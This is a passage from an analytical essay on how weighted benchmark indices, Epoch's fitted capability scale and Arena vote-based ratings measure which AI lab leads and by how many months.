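| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

A test's contribution to a lead on a weighted index is its weight multiplied by the gap between the models' scores. GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5.5 by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, so the test added 0.6 points to its index lead. Its 11-point advantage on CritPt added 1.1 points, even though that test has a smaller weight. A saturated test has almost no effect on the order of the top models, whatever its weight, because their scores on it are nearly the same.

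The scale used for each test also affects gaps on the index. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-type rating, which Artificial Analysis turns into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gap of 100 rating points then becomes five percentage points on the test and 0.75 points on the index. No divisor is obviously correct, and dividing by 1,000 instead would make every gap on AA-Briefcase count twice as much.

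A small weight in an index can change which lab leads. The day after version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index appeared, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 points to 58 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, or wrong guesses, on the same test. Carbon's much lower hallucination rate gained it about two index points over Opus 5.5, more than its one-point lead. If accuracy had received all 15%, Opus 5.5 would have stayed ahead by a point or so.

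The choice of tests also changes how much a model's score rises when it thinks for longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points between its lowest and highest effort settings on version 4.3 of the index, and 29 on version 5.0. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain doubled from 10 points to 20. A lab that lets its models think for longer therefore gains more on the newer tests.

### What the version changes did

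New versions of the index offer a natural experiment, because when the same models get different scores a few days or weeks apart, the difference comes from the change in the index.

Version 4.0, released in January 2026, is the least useful case. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics. The leading models had largely mastered the old tests, and the new ones lowered the best scores to around 50. GPT-5.2 then led with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place on the old version in November, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 before version 4.0 came out, so the new tests can't account for the whole change in order.

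The later changes are easier to read.

| Change | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 61, GPT-5.5 60, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57 | Opus 4.8 56, GPT-5.5 55, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.2, 4 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 first, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 first, GPT-6 Astra ahead of Meta's best model |
| 4.3 to 5.0, 27 October 2026 | Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 53, Gemini 4 Argon 53 | Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 |

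The scores before version 4.1 come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a copy of the table as it stood on 31 May. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on both versions. The table leaves out Claude Fable 5, which was no longer available. Google's gap to Opus 4.8 grew from four points to ten. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis shifted weight towards tests in which a model works through many steps on its own, and dropped IFBench, a saturated instruction-following test.

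Google's lag in months grew too. The best score rose by about two points a month on version 4.0 between January and May, and on version 4.1 between June and the start of September. At that pace, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about two months behind on the old version and between four and five on the new one. These figures are rough because each pace is based on only a handful of releases.

The September change is the cleanest example because only a day separates the two tables. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index, which put Astra four points above Sol and OpenAI ahead of Meta. The new tests, weights and grading caused the whole reversal. Version 4.2 added two tests on which Astra had improved, AA-Briefcase at 15% of the index and GDP.pdf at 10%. The weight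 of the office-work test, on which Astra had slipped, fell from 20% to 10%, and the weight of the customer-support test fell from 14% to 5%.

OpenAI's position improved between Thursday and Friday because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. The timing was lucky for OpenAI, but that doesn't mean Artificial Analysis intended to help it. Artificial Analysis had been preparing new tests for months and gave a sensible reason for removing GPQA Diamond, which top models had saturated. It also doubled the share of private material to 40%.

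In October, Opus 5.5 kept first place, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to one. Argon, which had been level with Astra, fell seven points behind it. These changes again came entirely from the new version. Carbon took first place the next day because Google had added a new model, while the set of tests stayed the same.

Even changing the grader can change a score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between first and second place on several dates in 2026.

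Scores from different versions therefore can't go on one trend line. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in May, 46 in June and 30 in September. Measuring its lag over that period requires scoring the newer and older models on the same version.

### How weights and pooling decide the order

The effect of weights is easiest to see with invented numbers.

| Model | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | Coding 40%, others 20% |
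|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| B | 58 | 60 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 56.8 |

B leads by one point with equal weights, but A leads by 1.2 points when coding counts for 40%. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when coding's weight passes about 32%. Real indices have changed their weights by similar amounts. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of its largest category from 25% to 34% and cut that of its smallest to 18%, before returning to equal weights in October.

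If A had scored higher than B in all four categories, no choice of category weights could have put B first. This gives a simple check of how solid a lead is. In version 5.0, six models each led at least one of the nine tests, and no lab's model passed the check.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared machine-learning methods on several established collections of tasks and found that choosing different tasks could substantially change which method looked best. They argue that a method can win because it suits the tasks its field happens to have adopted.

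Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a collection of tests as an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. One way to count the votes is to average the scores, as Artificial Analysis does. Another is to rank the models on each test and combine the ranks, which avoids having to decide how much a point on each test should count.

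If models are compared by their average rank across tests, adding a new model can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose X beats Y on three tests out of five. X's average rank is 1.4 and Y's is 1.6, so X wins. Now add a third model, Z, which comes last on the three tests that X won and between Y and X on the other two. X's average rank worsens to 1.8, while Y's is still 1.6, so Y wins, even though neither X nor Y has changed and Z is not the best model on any test. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that no reasonable way of combining rankings can rule out this kind of reversal in every case.

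Averaging scores avoids that reversal but makes the result depend on each test's scale, as with the division by 2,000. Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. In both groups, the more the individual tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. Index builders therefore face a trade-off, because tests that disagree make the ranking less stable but add information that tests in agreement mostly don't. The tests in the Artificial Analysis index disagree a lot, so based on this research, we would expect overnight reversals like the one in September.

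One reasonable defense of weighted averages is that every summary needs some rule, and people can at least inspect a fixed public one. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, many of its prompts, the names of the models it uses as judges, and its version history. Critics can apply other weights to the published scores and see whether a lead remains, which they can't do with a launch announcement that omits the tests on which a model did badly.

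This is a good argument for using an index instead of a company's own selection of benchmarks, but the rule is less fixed and less open than it sounds. Artificial Analysis changed the index eight times between June and November 2026, once on the day after a major launch. The questions or answers behind 60% of the index are also private, which makes it harder for labs to train on the tests but requires outsiders to trust the firm's judgment that those questions are sound.

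## Fitted capability scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average such as the Artificial Analysis index can compare only models evaluated on the same benchmarks, so each new version of the index starts a new series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for that work and supplied two of its five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, however, Epoch has full rights over the index itself.

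### How the fit works

One formula predicts the score of any model on any benchmark:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points, and α is the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The log-odds of the predicted score are α × (C − D), which is the ability-minus-difficulty rule from item response theory with a slope added.

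A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

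Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is two and a half years of progress for WeirdML and eleven months for ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep curve, like ARC-AGI, separates models well if their capabilities are close to its difficulty, but frontier models soon saturate it.

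Epoch can't observe C, D or α directly, so it infers them from test scores, using models that took more than one test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. On the older test, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 73%. Those scores differ by 1 in log-odds, so Q is 10 points above P. On a newer test, Q scores 50% and model R scores 73%, so R is 10 points above Q. R must then be 20 points above P, although they have no test in common, and the newer test must be 10 points harder than the older one.

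The estimates in this example all depend on Q. If Q were unusually weak on the newer test, that test would look harder than it is and R would look too strong. The more models two tests share, the less one model's unusual weakness affects the estimates. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the roughly 6,800 scores in a complete table.

Ho and colleagues then choose the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the frontier's steady rise on this scale isn't built into the method.

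### Why 130 and 150

Benchmark scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. An analyst therefore has to choose two values, and Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

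For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which it says puts the values in a convenient range. The 20 points between them have no other significance. If Epoch had chosen 100 and 200, every gap and the frontier's yearly rise would be five times as large, so a lead measured in months would be the same.

### Intervals and revisions

Epoch's current fit is Bayesian. It produces thousands of plausible combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each of which gives every model a somewhat different score. A model's published ECI is the average of its scores, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores outside that range provide little information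 about how strong or weak it is.

Epoch fixed the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two models have no uncertainty interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and the intervals are wider for models further from them. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the interval for GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5, is 2.3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, is 6.4 points wide, or about five and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace.

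The four highest-scoring models in those data are Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). Each model's interval includes the other three scores, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is not secure. But overlapping intervals can make a ranking look less certain than it is. If Epoch has slightly misjudged the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, all four scores are probably off in the same direction, and the differences between them are more accurate than the scores themselves. Judging a lead properly would require an interval for the difference between two models' scores.

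Scores at the top are uncertain partly because the hardest benchmarks are new and most results on them are close to zero. The curve is nearly flat there, so a large difference in capability barely changes the benchmark result. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated how difficult such benchmarks are.

Epoch fits all the values together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. If several strong new models do badly on a benchmark, the fit rates that benchmark as harder and raises the score of every older model that did well on it. In the data for Epoch's 2026 study of open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September data it is 10.7 points behind, although neither model has changed. At 14 points a year, the gap has grown from just under seven months to just over nine. Epoch has also replaced an older least-squares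 fit with the Bayesian one, which may account for part of the change.

A published ECI lead should therefore come with the date of the data as well as the dates of the models. Comparing one model's score from a May table with another's from a September table could easily make the estimated lead wrong by two months.

### A second dimension

Ho and colleagues found that some models scored higher or lower on particular benchmarks than the ECI formula predicted. If one number described a model completely, these differences would only be noise. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images.

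Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a more systematic search using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated sum that explains the most of what remains. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models.

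The main component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 0.30 for the exam questions in GPQA Diamond. A model that scores high on this component does well on nearly every benchmark, and the ECI is meant to measure this kind of broad ability.

The next component was much smaller. Epoch compared its size with what the same analysis finds in random numbers, and it was of borderline significance. These were its largest weights:

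| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an agent | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

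A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks it carries out on its own, than at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

Random noise would be unlikely to put five Claude models at one end of the component. But the method for filling in missing scores could have contributed to this grouping, since a Claude model's nearest neighbours are often other Claude models, and copying their scores makes the family look more uniform than it is. The component fits what Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, although both analyses use nearly the same data.

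A one-number index can understate how good a lab that specialises like this is at its specialty. Suppose its model performs at 158 on agentic tasks and 152 on vision and mathematics, while a rival's performs at 155 on everything. If half the benchmarks are agentic, the two models tie at 155. If only a third are, the specialised model scores about 154 and trails, even though it is three points, or about two and a half months, ahead on agentic tasks. Ho and colleagues say their own benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which would count against a lab whose model has Claude's profile. The index would also overstate how well that lab's model reads diagrams.

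Missing benchmark results add to the problem. If testers had run this specialised model on three agentic benchmarks and one in mathematics, it would score about 156.5, but with one agentic benchmark and three in mathematics it would score about 153.5 (assuming all the tests count equally). The three-point difference amounts to another two and a half months, and it depends only on which tests someone ran. The formula adjusts for how hard each test is, but it can't adjust for a model being better at some kinds of test.

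A fitted index also weights its benchmarks, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make the fit count it roughly twice, even though the questions were the same. The index gives no weight to benchmarks with Elo-style ratings. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that it leaves them out because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

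### Separate scales for coding and mathematics

Epoch AI publishes versions of the index for individual subjects, including software engineering and mathematics, and describes the method in *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one subject. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the subject to get a score. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

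On these scales, most generations of Claude score higher in software engineering than they do overall, and lower in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage persisted in May 2026 but that the weakness in mathematics might be disappearing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps. One point is about a month of frontier progress and well within the margin of error, so the general index no longer overstated these two models' mathematical ability by much.

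The subject scales can't show whether AI is improving faster at coding or at mathematics, because Epoch sets each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general index. If models had improved twice as much at mathematics as at coding between those two releases, both scales would still show a rise of 20 points. The scales can show a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models whose subject score moves from below its general score to above it. An analyst can also express a lead within one subject in months by dividing the gap in points by the monthly rise of that subject's frontier.

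The subject scales fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at their general scores, so neither can show any specialisation. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest Claudiness of any model in Epoch's analysis, and GPT-5 had the lowest. Other models' strengths and weaknesses are measured relative to these two, so fixing a different pair could make the gaps larger or smaller.

The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 and refitted the scale to make a Cyber ECI, which covers some models that have no general score. A lead on the general ECI is therefore, at best, indirect evidence of a lead in hacking.

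### Why tests can agree over years and disagree today

The usual argument for a single number is that benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The ECI's median correlation with the benchmarks was 0.90, partly because Epoch calculates the ECI from them.

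These correlations are high partly because the data cover many years. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the right order. But measuring a frontier lead means comparing models released within months of each other, and two tests can be highly correlated overall while ranking every such pair differently.

Suppose labs A and B each release one model a year for three years, and every model is better than all those from earlier years. Each year, A's model scores higher than B's on a coding test but lower on a mathematics test.

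| Model | Rank in coding | Rank in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A, year 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B, year 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, year 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, year 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A, year 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B, year 1 | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, higher than Epoch's median, although the tests have never put the same lab ahead. Epoch's correlations are therefore consistent with the results on the latest Artificial Analysis index, where six models each led at least one of nine tests.

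The same caution applies to one of the best checks on the ECI method. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate capability scores to time horizons, then tested the relationship on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the fitted scale tracks progress better than most single benchmarks do, but weaker evidence that it can separate the top three models in a given month, because two measures that both rise steadily for years will correlate closely even if they rank neighbouring models differently.

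Judging how far a single number can be trusted to measure leads would require correlations among models released in the same few months. Those correlations would probably be lower than ones covering a longer period, and they would be very uncertain because each window has so few models.

### One ability or many

Why benchmark scores rise together is an open question, and the answer affects how much a lead on any index means. Epoch's Claudiness analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

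AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, since a company that expected general ability to carry over would have less reason to buy that data. But the data could still bring developers wide benefits, so the spending isn't conclusive.

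A direct test would be to find a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for, and see whether scores on it follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. There is also a selection effect, because a test that the best models fail gets more attention than one on which they do as expected.

If the deep world is closer to the truth, every good benchmark measures the same thing with some error, and disagreements between benchmarks are mostly noise. The best metric is then the one with the least error, which favours an index built from many tests because combining them averages out the noise. A lab that is four months ahead on the index should also be about four months ahead on untested tasks.

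In a contingent world, a lead on an index is a lead on that index's mix of tasks. We can infer little from it about an untested task unless we know that the labs trained for that task. Disagreements between benchmarks then reflect what each lab trained for, and averaging discards that information. This would be another reason to follow Lewis's advice and ask narrower questions. A lead in one subject may also be easier to lose than a general lead, because a rival can concentrate all its effort on that subject.

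Current evidence fits something in between. A single general component accounts for far more of the variation than any other, which makes the ECI a sensible measure of progress over several years. The remaining differences are small by comparison, but so are the leads between top labs. A gap of three ECI points is small compared with the 36 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5, but it is larger than Fable 5's lead over OpenAI's best model.

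### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch's code to build AECI, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The internal and public data overlap too little for AECI scores to be comparable with Epoch's, so subtracting an OpenAI model's ECI from a Claude model's AECI doesn't measure a lead.

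METR used AECI to estimate how quickly Anthropic is improving in a November 2026 study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, a range that Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports.

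When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration if it made earlier progress look too slow. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case other labs' scores overstate what their models can do and Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide.

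nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with a comment from November 2026, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account each lab sped up once, at different times, and Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later. An industry-wide trend that already includes OpenAI's speed-up would then show less acceleration than Anthropic's alone, which is what METR found.

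METR guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both explanations could be partly right, and outsiders can't easily choose between them while most of METR's best evidence is redacted.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. In his view, the internal models rule that out.

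The dates an analyst picks matter more. In Epoch's public data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Fable 5 was still Anthropic's highest-scoring model on 1 September 2026, and measuring up to that date instead gives 17 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate of 13.

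The starting date can have an even larger effect. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same set of notes, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview it split its trend in two at an earlier model and compared the slopes. Progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) with the split at Opus 4.6. The slope of 67.4 depends on very few models, and Mythos Preview's score was less certain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

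Ho and colleagues tested how often a method of this kind finds an acceleration that isn't there. In artificial scores from models that improved at a constant rate, their procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's analysis differed from theirs and drew on much more than a single fitted line with a change in slope. Even so, the false positives are a good reason to give more weight to METR's wide range than to its central estimate.

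These estimates would also change a lead measured in months. A four-point lead equals 3.4 months if the frontier rises 14 points a year, but 2.4 months if it rises 1.4 times as fast and 1.8 months if it rises 1.9 times as fast.

A shorter lead in months doesn't necessarily mean the rival is catching up. Suppose the leader speeds up to about 27 points a year while the rival continues at 14. After six months, the gap has grown from four points to ten. That is less than five months of progress at the leader's pace, but the rival would need almost nine months at its own pace to reach the leader's current score.

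## Arena ratings from human votes

The ECI leaves out arena ratings, which come from people's votes. The best-known are from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

To turn votes between pairs of anonymous answers into ratings, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which means finding the ratings that make the actual results most likely. Users can also declare a tie, but leaving ties aside, the ratings predict each contest like this:

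chance that voters prefer model A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is A's rating minus its opponent's. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with a rival model in place of a benchmark. Voters should prefer A 50.7% of the time if it leads by 5 points, 52.9% if it leads by 20, and 64.0% if it leads by 100.

In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the text board with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 1,507. If those ratings are right, people who saw answers from both would choose Google's about 53 times in 100.

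The site first used the Elo method from chess, which updates two ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and can compare models that voters have never compared directly. If X wins 60% of its votes against Y, and Y wins 60% against Z, each gap is about 70 points, so the fit predicts that X would win 69% against Z. That prediction fails if Z is good at the things X is bad at.

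### How secure first place is

Ratings become more precise as votes arrive. In March 2026, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a margin of error of ±3 points after 103,000 votes, while GPT-5.4 had ±9 after about 5,000. If only direct contests between two models are counted, distinguishing a 20-point lead from a tie takes nearly 1,200 votes, and distinguishing a 5-point lead takes more than 18,000.

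Arena therefore gives each model a range of possible ranks, based on which intervals overlap. On its January 2026 board for answers that use web search, Arena (2026) rated a Google model at 1,213 ± 7 and two OpenAI models at 1,210 ± 8 and 1,199 ± 7. Each of the three could rank anywhere from first to third. If the errors are independent, the chance that Google's model was really better than OpenAI's best was only about 70%.

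As with the ECI, though, overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. Google's model was 14 points above OpenAI's second model, and the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points (the square root of 7² + 7²), so the lead was probably real even though the intervals touched.

### What voters reward

An arena rating measures users' preferences on whatever prompts they submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out that its users are disproportionately software developers. One sample of 33,000 prompts had dozens about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents.

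Many everyday prompts are so easy that good models do about equally well on them. Suppose models A and B each win half the votes on nine prompts out of ten, and A wins 75% of the votes on the tenth. A then wins 52.5% overall, which gives it a lead of 17 rating points, although its lead on the hard prompts alone would be 191. Ratings can in effect saturate this way even though they have no maximum. Arena added a leaderboard for expert-level prompts in November 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these prompts, 5.5% of the total, separate models more sharply.

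Voters can also prefer an answer for poor reasons, because those who can't check it have to judge it partly by how it looks. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, 2026) found that the number of citations influenced people's votes on search answers, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims.

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry fit for differences in answer length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists:

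log-odds that voters prefer A = 0.00576 × Δ + effect of differences in length and formatting

The fit estimates the ratings and the style effects together, so a model gets less credit for votes that its formatting would explain. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with OpenAI's best chat model for first place, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

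Style control can overcorrect, because a longer answer is sometimes better and a list can make it easier to use. It also doesn't adjust for tone, so a model can still win votes by being charming. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in search, and it returned the search leaderboard to ratings without style control while it studied why.

### A rating gap in months

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top text rating, 1,451, in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from late summer or early autumn 2025. The top rating was 1,502 by March 2026, according to CodeSOTA's *The Arena Ledger* (2026). It was only 1,506 in September, when Claude Fable 5 ranked first, and 1,527 by 22 November. The top rating therefore rose 76 points in 13 to 15 months. If the scale held steady, voters would prefer the new leader to the old one only about 61% of the time.

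Google's lead over Anthropic in November was 20 points. Its length in months depends heavily on the period used to calculate the pace.

| Period | Rise in top rating | Points a month | 20-point gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 to November 2026 | 76 | 5 to 6 | 3.5 to 4 |
| Autumn 2025 to March 2026 | 51 | 7 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| March to September 2026 | 4 | Less than 1 | 25 to 35 |
| September to November 2026 | 21 | 8 to 12 | About 2 |

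The longest period is the most sensible choice, but the ratings also have errors. If each rating has a margin of error of ±6, the gap between them has a margin of about ±8.5, so the lead could be from two months to almost six.

Measuring how long ago the frontier was at the follower's score gives a different answer. The top score was still 1,506 in September, about what Opus 5.5 scored in November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined the leaderboard on 30 September and now scores 1,520. If it scored about that from the start, Anthropic was less than two months behind.

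For OpenAI, looking back to when the frontier passed its level gives a longer lag than dividing the point gap by the average pace. GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15, so the company's best score was at most 1,493. That is at least 34 points behind Google, or about six months at the average pace. But Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in early February, still scored 1,496 in November, so the frontier had passed OpenAI's level more than nine months earlier. The two estimates differ because the top rating barely moved for half the year.

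### Why gaps between old models change

In September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was seven points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In November it was five points behind, though Arena listed both at the same settings as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash was new to the board in September, so chance may explain much of the swing. But a gap can also change for reasons that collecting more votes wouldn't fix.

A lab's lead in Arena ratings can change because the mix of prompts changes, even if the models stay the same. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of English prompts but only 40% of other prompts. Model A would lead by 36 rating points with the 2023 mix and by eight with the 2025 mix.

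New models can also change the rating gap between models A and B, because each rating depends on results against every opponent. If a newcomer beats A more often than the ratings predict and B less often than they predict, A's rating falls relative to B's, even if A still beats B as often as before. A model that leaves the leaderboard keeps a rating based on old prompts and rivals.

Arena sometimes changes where its votes come from. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons partway through. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same lab as the one that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added terms to its rating calculation to correct for both biases.

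### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that had models on the leaderboard and had noticed that one of them appeared in few contests. The researchers' main complaint was that a lab could test variants privately, see how they all scored, and release only the best. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon.

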